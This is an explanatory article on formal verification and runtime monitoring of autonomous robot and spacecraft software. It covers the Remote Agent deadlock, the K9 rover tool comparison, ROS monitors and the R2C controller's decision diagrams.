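On the Friday after the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error with formal methods. The group knew only that the error involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. They had no contact with the people who had debugged it, and set themselves a deadline of Monday, when those people would return.

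The researchers split into two teams. The first read the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The whole subsystem had 10,000 lines, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. On Saturday the first team gave the second those lines and explained the data structures, but did not point to the suspected bug. The second team spent most of its time working out what the code did. By Sunday morning it had a small model, and the model checker reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

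The tool was Java PathFinder, which the group had built because translating Lisp into PROMELA by hand had taken so long in 1997. Its first version translated Java programs into PROMELA, which SPIN then checked. Since the executive was written in Lisp, the team still had to rewrite the relevant part in Java by hand. This took about two hours once they knew which lines to model.

Havelund and colleagues make clear that people did much of the work of finding the error. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The model checker then confirmed their suspicion by producing the exact sequence of steps. That helps an engineer convince colleagues that a bug is real, but it is a smaller achievement than locating an error in 10,000 unfamiliar lines of code. Honeywell provided a stricter test with DEOS, its aircraft operating system, which contained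 an error that testing had not uncovered. Lowry reports that the company gave his group no details of the error, and that the group found a subtle fault in how the system managed the time allotted to each thread, again by modelling the code in Java.

The weekend model also contained an unproven simplification. The event counter in the Lisp code could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the team made the model's counter restart at 0 after 2. Three new events then look the same as none, which could in principle create errors in the model that the program doesn't have.

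The group later built a tool that makes this kind of simplification systematically. It replaces the counters with the answers to yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the task's count equals the event's count. An automated prover then works out how each line of the program affects the answers. If the counts are equal and the event's count goes up by one, the answer changes to no. If the counts already differ, the answer after the increase may be unknown, so the model checker has to explore both possibilities. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and perhaps more. A proof that it never deadlocks also holds for the original, but if it does deadlock, somebody has to check whether the original can too.

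Java PathFinder's second version no longer needed SPIN. It ran compiled Java programs on its own virtual machine and stored each state it reached. Lowry estimates that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. NASA also worked on the languages in which plans are written. Brat's *Software Verification for Space Applications* describes one of these, PLEXIL, which has a formal semantics.

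### A controlled comparison on the K9 rover

Testers and model checkers did not get the same code and the same number of hours in the Remote Agent case, but they did in a later Ames experiment. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2004) compared four techniques on the executive of K9, an experimental Mars rover.

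K9's executive interprets plans in which each step has conditions. In one example, the first drive must end within 20 seconds, and the second must start within 10 seconds after that. The original program had 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 implemented its core functions. The researchers translated a reduced version into 7,300 lines of Java for three of the teams, and another into C for the fourth.

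Each team had two members, chosen for their experience with the technique they were to use:

- The testing team ran the program on different plans and examined its output.
- The runtime analysis team had one tool that looked for signs of deadlocks and data races in the record of a single run, and another that compared a run with temporal formulas. A data race occurs when two threads use the same variable at the same time and at least one of them changes it.
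- The model checking team used the second version of Java PathFinder.
- The static analysis team used PolySpace, a commercial tool that looks for errors such as division by zero without running the program.

After three days of training, the teams received three successive versions of the code and had 16 hours for each. They worked for nearly 400 hours in all and reported every hour on how they had spent their time.

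The researchers seeded the code with errors that the executive's developers had once made and corrected. They took 12 from the development records, but used one for training and found that another was unreachable in the translated code, which left ten: four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in the execution of plans. Real errors are more convincing than invented ones, but the researchers point out that these were probably the easiest to find by ordinary testing, since the developers had already found them, so the choice may have favoured the testers.

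The testers still did worst on concurrency. Brat and colleagues describe what happened with three of the deadlocks and the data race:

| Seeded error | Found by testing | Found by runtime analysis | Found by model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subtle deadlock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most complex deadlock | No | No | Yes |
| Data race | No | Yes, in all three versions | Yes, in the last version |

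The runtime tool checks for locks that threads take in conflicting orders. If one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, the tool reports a possible deadlock even if none occurred during the run. It takes little effort to use and gave no false alarms in the experiment. But it can't detect a deadlock in which a thread waits for a signal that never comes, so it missed the most complex deadlock. The deadlock on Deep Space One was also of this kind, so the tool that takes the least effort would have missed it too.

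Model checking beat testing in every category, which surprised the researchers. The testers tried malformed plans but missed both of the seeded errors that such plans trigger, because they hadn't worked through the combinations systematically. Runtime analysis did best on the plan errors. Writing a formula for every plan took too long, though, so its users often read the program's printed output instead, as the testers did.

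Model checking required a great deal of analysis. The researchers had given the model checking team a simplified model of time in which any time could follow any other. The first error it produced was a false alarm, which took the team hours to establish. They replaced it with a more realistic model that produced fewer false alarms but could miss real errors because it left out some possible timings. Some of the markings for where the model checker could ignore interleavings were also wrong and could hide errors. A generator that should have produced all plans up to a certain size left some out, so the team missed a plan error until the last version. After the first version, preparation took less time and false alarms became rarer, so the initial effort may be easier to justify on a long project.

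The ranking looks less clear when the unseeded errors are included. The teams reported 18 previously unknown errors, including three deadlocks. Model checking found only two of the 18, each of which another team also found. The testers found two of the unknown deadlocks after they began changing thread priorities and inserting delays, a crude way of controlling the scheduler. Brat and colleagues left all 18 errors out of their comparison because they couldn't tell how many were the same bug in different forms. This choice is defensible, but it excludes the evidence least favourable to model checking.

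They also left out static analysis, because that team had worked on different code and looked for different errors. The static analysis runs generally took about eight hours, and users overlooked some obvious errors among the many warnings. But the warnings also led users to read the code closely, and in doing so they found four logic errors that the tool could not have detected.

Each technique was used by only two people, so one gifted or tired participant could have changed the result, and the researchers do not claim that it generalises. Several of the researchers had also helped to build the tools they were comparing. The finding about concurrency is still credible because it agrees with the Remote Agent case and because testers cannot choose the order in which threads run. The evidence on plan errors supports combining techniques, which the researchers went on to do. In their system,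 a model checker generates every plan up to a given size, along with the temporal formulas that each plan's execution should satisfy. A monitor then checks the executive against those formulas as it runs each plan.

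## Which verification techniques can run while the robot is acting?

SPIN's searches of the Remote Agent model took between half a second and 20 seconds. That is quick for offline work, but a robot can't wait that long before every command, especially while moving. A technique that runs during the mission has to finish checking each command before the hardware needs it.

### Four requirements for an online controller

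The LAAS group set four requirements for a controller that works under this constraint: observability, controllability, a synchronous cycle of bounded length, and verifiability.

Observability means that the controller receives every event its rules depend on. Suppose a warehouse robot must not exceed walking pace while it carries a box. If workers load the robot by hand and it has no weight sensor, the controller receives no message about the box and keeps applying the rule for an empty robot.

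Controllability means that the controller can prevent or stop what its rules forbid. Suppose the rover's camera mast starts a calibration sweep whenever its power comes back, without a request. The controller then cannot enforce a rule that the mast stays still while the arm moves, even if it receives a report of every sweep. Some events, such as a jam in the arm, will always be uncontrollable, but the controller must control at least one step on each path to a forbidden state.

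In a synchronous cycle, the controller collects the events that have arrived, decides on all of them using the same state, and issues its answers before handling new ones. Suppose a request to drive and a request to unfold the arm arrive almost together, and two threads check them separately. Both requests pass because the rover is standing still with its arm stowed at each check. A synchronous controller would accept at most one of them.

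The cycle must also have a known maximum length. Minnie, a wheeled LAAS robot that Ingrand describes in *Verification of Autonomous Robots*, can travel at 8 metres per second. Its periodic tasks repeat every 10 to 200 milliseconds. The task that stops it for obstacles repeats every 50 milliseconds, in which time Minnie can travel 40 centimetres. If a controller usually responded within a millisecond but sometimes paused for half a second to free unused memory, Minnie could travel four metres before a stop request got through.

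Verifiability means that engineers can analyse the controller's rules with formal tools. Suppose one developer writes that a rover's wheels may start only if the motor heater is on, and another, to save energy, writes that the heater may be on only while the wheels turn. Together these rules stop the rover from ever moving. If the rules are written as logical formulas, a model checker can reveal the problem beforehand by showing that no reachable state has the wheels turning. When the rules are in two separate files of hand-written C++, the team may not notice the problem until the controller rejects the first drive.

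### Searching every state or testing the current one

Exhaustive model checking, theorem proving and static analysis normally take place before the mission. A model checker must explore every reachable state, a theorem prover often needs a person to guide it, and a static analyser examines the whole program, which took about eight hours per run in the K9 experiment. During the mission, a controller can evaluate constraints on the current state, as R2C does. A runtime monitor can also store a summary of earlier events to check rules about their order and timing.

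Checking the robot's current state takes far less computation than checking every possible state. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe the robot, such as whether the arm is out and whether the wheels are turning. They allow 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. A model checker that visited a million states per second would need about 18 minutes to visit them all, or almost 13 days with ten more facts. A program that checks only the current state needs at most 30 tests, or 40 with the extra facts, if it tests each fact only once, as a decision diagram does. In practice a model checker may have fewer states to visit, because many combinations are unreachable.

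*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contrast in terms of complexity theory. Checking one recorded run takes time polynomial in its length. Checking all possible runs of a system is typically PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Even polynomial growth can be too much for a controller, since the millionth command of a mission must not take longer to check than the first. An online monitor therefore needs to keep a fixed-size summary of the run instead of the full record.

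### Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

Statistical model checking also takes place before the mission, but it examines a random sample of simulated runs instead of every state. Suppose engineers want to know how likely the rover is to get back before nightfall. They accept an error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance that the error is larger (δ = 0.05). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sufficient number of runs:

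- n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445

The size of the model doesn't appear in this formula. A larger model may make each run slower, but it doesn't require more runs.

However, a sample can miss rare failures. If a dangerous order of events occurs in one run out of 100,000, there is about an 83% chance (0.99999^18,445) that none of 18,445 runs will include it. This matters for concurrent programs such as the one on Deep Space One, which deadlocked even though the deadlock had not occurred in 300 hours of testing.

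*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to robots that combine behaviour trees with ROS 2. ROS 2 is the current version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used platform through which a robot's programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Engineers describe the nodes and the environment as state machines. AS2FM translates these and the behaviour tree into Markov decision processes, models in which a step can have several outcomes, each with its own probability. Henkel and colleagues found problems in a robot arm's software using a check that took less than a second on consumer hardware. The checking time grew linearly with the size of the model.

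A rover that can stand still could take a second to run such a check between two plans, although Henkel and colleagues propose using the method at design time. The check is too slow for individual commands, and an estimated probability is a poor basis for allowing a command that might break the arm.

The simulated runs are also only as good as the model. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". Simulation can still be useful despite this gap. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who found that a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Those bugs were already known, though, and finding unknown ones is harder.

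The gap is one reason to keep checking during the mission. LAAS-CNRS's *Decisional Architectures* describes safety monitors based on formal models as the ultimate safeguard where offline methods reach their limits.

### What a monitor can decide

At any moment a monitor has only the run so far, and the run could continue in many ways. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues describe three possible verdicts. The monitor returns "true" if the run already satisfies the property, "false" if the run violates it, and "?" if there is not enough information yet. For a verdict to be final, no later event may be able to change it. Which final verdicts are possible depends on the property:

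| Property | Can a finite run prove it true? | Can a finite run prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never drives with its arm out | No | Yes |
| The rover eventually reaches its base | Yes | No |
| Every photograph request eventually leads to a photograph | No | No |
| The rover reaches its base within two hours | Yes | Yes |
| After every stop request, the speed is zero within 0.5 seconds | No | Yes |

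"The rover eventually reaches its base" is a liveness property. Even after a week of driving without reaching it, the rover might still arrive tomorrow, so the verdict stays at "?" until it does. The monitor therefore can't report a violation, even if the rover never arrives.

With the deadline "within two hours", the monitor can return "false". Engineers need a reason for the number, such as battery life, because too short a deadline causes false alarms and too long a deadline delays the warning. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues gave the monitor such rules in their own case study of a drone's battery supervisor. For example, a request to change the warning lights must follow a change in battery status within 100 time steps.

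A model checker can refute the version without a deadline, as SPIN refuted the abort property. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) gives a small example in which two programs publish values and two others subscribe to them. The model checker UPPAAL proved that subscriber 1 eventually receives a value from publisher 2, and refuted the claim that subscriber 2 eventually receives one from publisher 1. Observing a running system could not have refuted that claim, however long the observation lasted.

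### A monitor with a clock

In Ingrand (2018), in *Validation and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the time for an emergency stop is among the properties to check on a driverless shuttle. A monitor for "after a stop request, speed is zero within 0.5 seconds" needs only two states, idle and waiting, and a clock. It follows four rules:

- If a stop request arrives while the monitor is idle and the robot is moving, set the clock to zero and start waiting.
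- If a speed of zero arrives while the clock shows at most 0.5 seconds, return to idle.
- If the clock passes 0.5 seconds while the monitor is waiting, report a violation.
- If another stop request arrives while the monitor is waiting, leave the clock alone.

The last rule prevents a new stop request from resetting a clock that is already running. Otherwise, an executive that repeated its request every 0.2 seconds would keep postponing the deadline, and the monitor would never report a robot with broken brakes. One clock is enough for any number of requests, because the oldest request has the earliest deadline, and reaching zero speed before that deadline satisfies all of them.

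Here is the monitor running on two traces, each with a speed report every 0.1 seconds. In trace B, the executive sends a second stop request after 0.3 seconds.

| Seconds since first request | Speed in trace A (m/s) | Monitor | Speed in trace B (m/s) | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.8 | Waiting | 0.8 | Waiting |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Waiting | 0.7 | Waiting |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Waiting | 0.6 | Waiting |
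| 0.3 | 0.2 | Waiting | 0.5 | Waiting |
| 0.4 | 0 | Idle | 0.4 | Waiting |
| 0.5 | 0 | Idle | 0.3 | Waiting |
| 0.6 | 0 | Idle | 0.2 | Violation |

In trace B, the monitor reports the violation up to 0.1 seconds late, because it checks its clock only when a speed report arrives. If the wheel module crashed after 0.2 seconds and sent no more reports, the monitor would never report a violation. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes generated monitors for ROS 2 robots that also run when new data arrives, so a rule with a deadline needs some message that keeps coming, such as a regular clock signal. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a monitoring library whose ROS node runs at a fixed frequency instead.

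Even a monitor that reports without delay can report this violation only after the robot has failed to stop in time. The report can still trigger an emergency brake, but a controller can act before a violation becomes unavoidable only if it has a model of what can happen next.

### Reporting a violation or blocking a command

Many monitoring tools for robots only issue reports, so another program must act on those reports to protect the robot. The tool of Perez and colleagues translates requirements from structured English into temporal logic and generates ROS 2 nodes that publish a message when the robot violates a requirement. RTAMT publishes a number that measures how far the robot is from violating a rule. For "stay at least 1 metre from obstacles", a distance of 1.3 metres gives 0.3, and a negative number means a violation. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner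 and colleagues, 2025) explains RTLola, which computes statistics and verdicts from streams of sensor readings. The tutorial's example is a drone that observes other flying objects in its path.

A monitor can block a command only if it sits between the sender and the receiver. ROSRV, an early tool by Huang and colleagues, replaces the ROS Master, the node that connects the others, so that communication passes through its monitors. ROSMonitoring keeps the Master and reroutes the channels that an engineer lists in a configuration file. Messages on a channel the engineer forgets to list bypass the monitor. A separate program, the oracle, evaluates the formulas and sends back verdicts. In logging mode the monitor passes on every message, including those that break a rule, while in filtering mode it blocks the violations.

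Blocking is harder for tasks that take time, such as driving to a point, which ROS 2 handles as "actions". A client node sends a goal to a server node, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and finally returns a result. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to actions. Its monitor rejects a forbidden goal in the server's place, because the client would be left waiting for an answer if the goal were simply dropped. To stop a goal the server has already accepted, the monitor has to request a cancellation. Suppressing a progress report keeps it from the client but doesn't stop the robot.

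Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One software package handled the driving and another the arm, and neither had complete information about the robot's state. The monitor enforced three rules:

- The robot may start to drive only if the arm is stowed or in a compact carrying position.
- Nobody may start an arm movement during a drive.
- Nobody may open the gripper during a drive.

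In one scenario, the robot received a request to unfold its arm during a five-metre drive. Without the monitor, the arm moved during the drive, but with it, the arm stayed in place and the drive continued. In another scenario, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open its gripper after two metres. It dropped the box only without the monitor.

These runs show that a monitor can enforce an arm rule without changes to the software on either side. However, they tested the first rule only with permitted requests. The rules also have a gap. Suppose a request to unfold the arm arrives while the robot is standing still, and a request to drive follows before the joints have moved. The arm request passes because the robot is not driving, and the drive request passes because the joint readings still match the stowed position. The arm then unfolds during the drive. The rules need the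 same refinement as the toy rover's model, counting the arm as out as soon as an arm request passes.

### The delay that a monitor adds

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the effect of monitoring on a server that computes Fibonacci numbers, varying the number of requests, the length of the sequences and the number of client–server pairs. With a single pair, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all settings, the median added time rose from 5.45 milliseconds for the shortest sequences to 16.80 for the longest, because longer sequences produce more and larger messages. The median run took 6.52 times as long with the monitor as without it.

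That factor would be much smaller for a real drive, since the Fibonacci tasks finish almost immediately. An extra 17 milliseconds, spread over all the messages of the action, would hardly lengthen a one-minute drive. But the same delay would exceed the period of Minnie's fastest tasks, so this monitor suits requests that start an activity better than a rapid stream of speed commands. In the benchmark, the oracle approved everything without evaluating a formula, and the goals ran one after another. Real rules and simultaneous goals could add to the delay.

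Putting messages in the right order can take far longer. In the battery case study, status messages often reached the monitor before the readings they were based on, so the monitor reported false violations. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues fixed this with a buffer that releases its oldest message only once it holds one from every channel. The false violations disappeared, but a channel with infrequent messages now delayed all the others. Messages piled up until the second request to change the lights, about 60 readings into the run, when the battery had fallen to 40%. At 25 readings per second, the earliest messages must have waited more than two seconds, too long for the monitor to enforce a half-second stopping rule.

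The buffer can also cause a deadlock in filtering mode. For example, the monitor may hold a battery reading until a request to change the lights arrives, while the program that would send that request is waiting for the reading, so neither can proceed. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had to add a message channel to their case study to avoid a deadlock like this. Without reordering, the monitor's delay on a request to change the lights appeared negligible.

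The published benchmark gives medians, but a bounded cycle requires a maximum time, which offline analysis can help establish. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes how Dust and colleagues modelled ROS 2 programs in UPPAAL to check how long a program can take to respond to a message and whether its message buffers can overflow. Their later models also include interruptions by the operating system. If the model's assumptions about the processor hold, running such a check before the mission can provide the time limit that a monitor needs during it.

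Copilot, the monitoring language used for the nodes of Perez and colleagues, makes it easier to bound the memory and computation a monitor needs. NASA uses it to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot monitor may use only a fixed number of past values, stored in an array of constant size. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that the C code generated from the monitor contains no loops or recursion. The work per step therefore has a fixed upper limit, however long the mission lasts.

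CopilotVerifier, a tool by Scott and colleagues, proves for each monitor that the generated C code gives the same outputs as the original Copilot program for all inputs. It compares the two programs step by step and shows that if their states correspond before a step, they still correspond after it. The team built the tool in just under a year and found several bugs in Copilot. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for the input 0 in Copilot's definition but 1 in the C code. With this bug, a rule such as "the arm may move only if the sign of the rover's speed is 0" would have blocked the arm even when the rover was standing still.

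When a monitored condition becomes true, the generated code calls a function that the application's developers must supply. On a robot, this function could reject a command or stop the wheels, but CopilotVerifier proves only that the monitor calls it at the right moments with the right values.

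## How can every command be checked in under a millisecond?

R2C, the LAAS execution controller, checks requests against rules that its developers compile into a graph before the mission. On the rover Dala, one cycle of checking took less than 0.4 milliseconds. The design combines ideas from two older systems, a railway interlocking with a separate safety checker and a compiler that turned lists of rules into a form a robot could evaluate in a predictable time.

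### The safety bag in a railway interlocking

An interlocking is equipment that stops railway signallers from setting up conflicting train movements. Suppose a signaller tries to clear a signal to let a train into platform 2. The interlocking must block the command if another train is standing there, if the points lead to platform 3, or if a route already set for another train crosses the same track. Elektra, which Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985, does this in software, so a programming error could give two trains a green signal for the same track.

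*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes two channels of different design. One channel works out the commands for points and signals. The other, called the safety bag, checks those commands against its own rules, and a command takes effect only if it passes. The designers planned to write the rules as if-then statements, with roughly 100 to 200 in the prototype. For example, a rule might be "if a section of track is occupied, the signal at its entrance is red".

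Elektra also has triplicated computers, so two working ones can outvote a faulty one. This protects against broken hardware, but not against a programming error if all three run the same program. The second channel protects against such errors because its designers are unlikely to make the same mistake in a different kind of program.

The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Railways were therefore willing to rely on the design, although the number of installations doesn't measure how often the safety bag stopped a dangerous command. Checking commands is also easier on a railway than on a robot, because holding a train at a red signal is nearly always safe and railway engineers had decades to settle their rules. Robot developers usually have to write theirs from scratch.

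Robot designers still use the same division of work. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) proposes an architecture in which an intelligent control system handles routine operation and a separate safety system monitors it. The safety system consists of "safety instrumented functions", a term from industrial plants for functions that detect a dangerous condition and bring the plant to a safe state.

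### KHEOPS and the cost of a decision tree

Before R2C, LAAS used a tool called KHEOPS, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as checking a set of propositional rules in real time. Each rule has the form "conditions → actions" and uses only statements that are true or false, such as "the arm is stowed".

A simple interpreter for such rules would go through the list, carry out any rule whose conditions hold, and start again, since one rule's action can make another rule's conditions true. The number of rounds depends on the situation, so the response time is hard to predict. KHEOPS instead builds a decision tree from the rules beforehand. Each branching point tests one condition, and the robot follows a single path from the root to a leaf.

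Following a path through the tree is fast, but the tree can become enormous. A complete tree over n yes-or-no conditions contains 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which is 31 for five conditions and 1,048,575 for twenty. Many of its branches are duplicates, because different situations can leave the same conditions to test. R2C uses a structure closely modelled on an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which tests the conditions in a fixed order and merges identical branches, turning the tree into a graph.

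### One cycle of R2C

R2C originally stood for "Requests and Resources Checker". Later publications call it the "Requests and Reports Checker", which is a better description of its input. Each cycle has four steps:

1. R2C reads the events that have arrived: new requests from the executive or a module, and reports from modules whose activities have ended.
2. It updates its record of the state, which includes the activities now running and the latest results.
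3. It tests the constraints on the state that would result if it accepted the new requests.
4. It passes each acceptable request to its module. If the state would be forbidden, it rejects a request or kills an activity that is already running.

The events can arrive at any moment. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues point out that a robot's functional level runs many activities in parallel, and that higher-level programs start them with asynchronous requests. They conclude that the functional level needs built-in protection against these requests. R2C provides some of this protection from outside the modules by collecting the requests and testing them together.

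R2C can track modules as different as a camera and a set of wheels because GenoM builds them all from one template. Every activity waits for a request, starts, executes, ends or stops early, and then returns a report. Py and Ingrand therefore give the controller a generic representation of how the system behaves, and developers add the constraints for a particular robot.

When a report arrives, R2C updates its own state before forwarding the report to the executive, according to Ingrand's 2003 overview, *Architectures Logicielles pour la Robotique Autonome*. If R2C forwarded the report first, the executive might learn that the camera mount had stopped and immediately request a picture while R2C still had the mount recorded as moving. R2C would then reject a valid request.

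When an activity in a GenoM module is killed, it runs its own closing code, which may reset parameters and send an error signal, before the module returns its report. When a new activity starts, the module interrupts any of its other activities that are incompatible with it. R2C handles conflicts between modules, such as the one in the camera example.

### The camera rule as a formula

Developers write R2C's constraints in a language called ExoGEN. For each request, they specify the contexts in which it is valid and, optionally, how it uses resources. In the LAAS group's published example, a camera sits on a pan-and-tilt unit, a motorised mount that turns it sideways and up or down. The camera may take a picture only after initialisation, and the unit must also be still if the picture has high or medium resolution.

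This rule needs five yes-or-no variables:

- **S:** the camera is taking a picture, or is about to because of a new request.
- **I:** the camera has been through initialisation.
- **P:** the pan-and-tilt unit is moving.
- **H:** the picture has high resolution.
- **M:** the picture has medium resolution.

With → for "implies", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes:

- S → (I ∧ ((H ∨ M) → ¬P))

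An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so A → B means the same as ¬A ∨ B. Applying this to both arrows gives a formula that is easier to compile:

- ¬S ∨ (I ∧ (¬P ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬M)))

The compiler picks a variable, works out what remains of the formula if the variable is true and if it is false, and repeats this with the next variable. Taking the variables in the order S, I, P, H, M gives these steps:

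1. If S is false, the whole formula is true, because nobody is taking a picture. If S is true, I ∧ (¬P ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬M)) remains.
2. If I is false, the remaining formula is false. If I is true, ¬P ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬M) remains.
3. If P is false, the formula is true, whatever the resolution. If P is true, ¬H ∧ ¬M remains.
4. If H is true, the formula is false. If H is false, ¬M remains.
5. If M is true, the formula is false. If M is false, it is true.

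Each step becomes one node of the diagram. "Accept" and "forbid" are the two end points, and all paths share them:

| Node | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S: is there a picture? | Go to node 2 | Accept |
| 2 | I: is the camera initialised? | Go to node 3 | Forbid |
| 3 | P: is the unit moving? | Go to node 4 | Accept |
| 4 | H: is the resolution high? | Forbid | Go to node 5 |
| 5 | M: is the resolution medium? | Forbid | Accept |

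The diagram has five nodes instead of the 31 tests in a complete tree.

### Running requests through the diagram

Suppose the camera is initialised, the unit is turning, and the executive requests a low-resolution picture. The answers at nodes 1, 2 and 3 are yes, and those at nodes 4 and 5 are no. The path ends at "accept" after five tests, and R2C passes the request to the camera module.

If the executive requests a high-resolution picture in the same situation, the first three answers are the same, but the answer at node 4 is yes. The path ends at "forbid" after four tests, and R2C rejects the request before the camera module receives it. The executive can then wait for the unit to stop or request a low-resolution picture instead.

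The same diagram also covers the reverse order of events. Suppose the unit is still, the camera is taking a high-resolution picture, and the executive sends a request to turn the unit. This request would make P true, and the path through the diagram would lead to "forbid". R2C can then reject the movement and let the camera finish. A condition attached only to picture requests would have missed this case, just as a condition on drive requests alone failed to protect the toy rover's arm.

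Rejection is not always possible. Suppose the camera has an electrical fault during a picture and reports that it has lost its initialisation. R2C cannot reject a fault that has already happened, so I becomes false while S is true. S is the only variable in the rule that R2C can still change, so R2C makes it false by killing the picture.

If requests to take a high-resolution picture and to move the unit arrive in the same cycle, R2C can't allow both, but dropping either one is enough. The formula doesn't determine which to drop, so the developers need to fix a priority. The choice only affects efficiency here, but it would matter more if one of the requests were part of an emergency manoeuvre.

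### A limit on time, but not on size

No path tests a variable twice, so a path can't have more tests than there are variables, even if the diagram has a million nodes.

The order of the variables affects how many nodes the diagram needs. The camera rule takes five nodes in the order used above but six in the order H, P, M, I, S, which requires separate P nodes for high-resolution pictures and for all others. The difference can be far greater with more rules. Suppose a rover must avoid three pairs of activities: driving with the arm out, drilling while transmitting, and taking a picture while the mast turns. If the compiler keeps the two variables of each pair next to each other, the diagram has only six nodes, because after each pair it only has to track whether that pair has broken the rule.

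If the compiler instead tests one variable from every pair before any of their partners, the diagram has 14 nodes. It needs a separate branch for each combination of the first three answers, since each combination leaves different partners to check. For n pairs, the good order needs 2n nodes and the bad one needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. With twenty pairs, that is 40 nodes compared with 2,097,150. Both diagrams need at most 40 tests per path, so a bad order takes more memory and compiling time but doesn't break the time limit.

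The limit applies only to the test in step 3 of the cycle. Reading events and updating the state take longer when more messages arrive, so bounding the whole cycle also requires limiting how many messages R2C handles per cycle.

### Requests with arguments

A picture request takes a resolution as its argument, but each node of a decision diagram can only test whether a variable is true or false. The compiler therefore has to split "a picture is running at resolution r" into one variable for whether a picture is running (S) and two for the value of r (H and M). Low resolution needs no variable because it is the only option left when H and M are both false.

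The compiler only needs to distinguish between values that the rules treat differently. High and medium resolution have the same effect in the camera rule, so one variable, "high or medium", can replace H and M, and the diagram shrinks to four nodes. The same approach works for numbers. Infinitely many speeds are possible, but if one rule applies to speeds above 0.5 metres per second and another to speeds above 1, the controller needs to distinguish only three ranges: up to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and above 1.

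Splitting values into ranges doesn't work for every rule. For example, "the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the obstacle" compares two changing quantities, so no fixed set of ranges captures it exactly. Another program would have to make the comparison and give R2C the result as a yes-or-no fact, and any proof about the diagram would depend on that program being correct.

### Examining the diagram before the mission

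Engineers can use the same diagram offline to find mistakes in the rules. Suppose somebody adds a rule for panoramas that allows pictures only while the pan-and-tilt unit is moving. The rule makes sense alone, but together with the original rule it makes every high- and medium-resolution picture impossible. An engineer can find the conflict by setting S and H to true in the combined diagram and searching for a path to "accept". There is none, so R2C would reject every high-resolution request.

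An engineer can also count how many states a rule forbids. With three possible resolutions and the variables S, I and P, the camera example has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states, of which 16 are acceptable and 8 forbidden. If a change meant to be small raises the number of forbidden states to 20, it is worth rechecking. Comparing two versions of a rule set is also easy, because two formulas with the same meaning always produce the same fully reduced diagram if the variables are in the same order.

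These checks concern single states, but the offline validation that Py and Ingrand propose also covers temporal properties, which concern sequences of states. An example is that the rover can always return to a state in which it can take a picture. The camera rule isn't enough to verify this, because it requires the camera to be initialised but doesn't describe how that happens. The analysis also needs a model of how requests and reports change the state, and the controller's generic representation of activities can help supply it. Even then, the analysis covers only the rules and the model, not the program code that reads messages and updates the state.

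### Results on Dala

Dala is a LAAS rover built on an ATRV, a four-wheeled outdoor robot made by iRobot. R2C's developers wrote 14 rules for Dala, which the compiler turned into a diagram in under half a second. The longest path through the diagram had 28 nodes, and a cycle took less than 0.4 milliseconds.

A request that arrives just after a cycle has begun has to wait for the next one. If the cycles follow each other without a pause, the longest delay is just under two cycles, or 0.8 milliseconds. Even Minnie, the faster LAAS robot, would travel only about 6 millimetres in that time at top speed. This short delay leaves time to check more rules, since each new yes-or-no variable adds at most one test to the longest path, and the 28 tests on Dala averaged at most about 14 microseconds each.

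There is less evidence that the checks are useful than that they are fast. Py and Ingrand report that the controller caught design errors. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would be, because the errors were the developers' own mistakes and the controller intercepted them on working robots. But it doesn't show how many dangerous requests would get through. To estimate that, someone would have to introduce faults on purpose, as the LAAS researchers did in their experiment with two planners, and count the ones that R2C missed.

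### Limits of the design

R2C checks whether the next state is acceptable, but not whether the robot can avoid forbidden states afterwards. Suppose a rover is standing on a loose slope when R2C receives a request to drill. The rules forbid moving while the drill is in the rock, but the rover is standing still, so R2C accepts. Then the ground gives way and the rover slides. R2C can end the drilling, but it can't pull out the drill or stop the slide. A person could prevent this by adding a rule against drilling on steep ground, but R2C wouldn't detect on its own that an acceptable state can lead to a forbidden one through an event it doesn't control.

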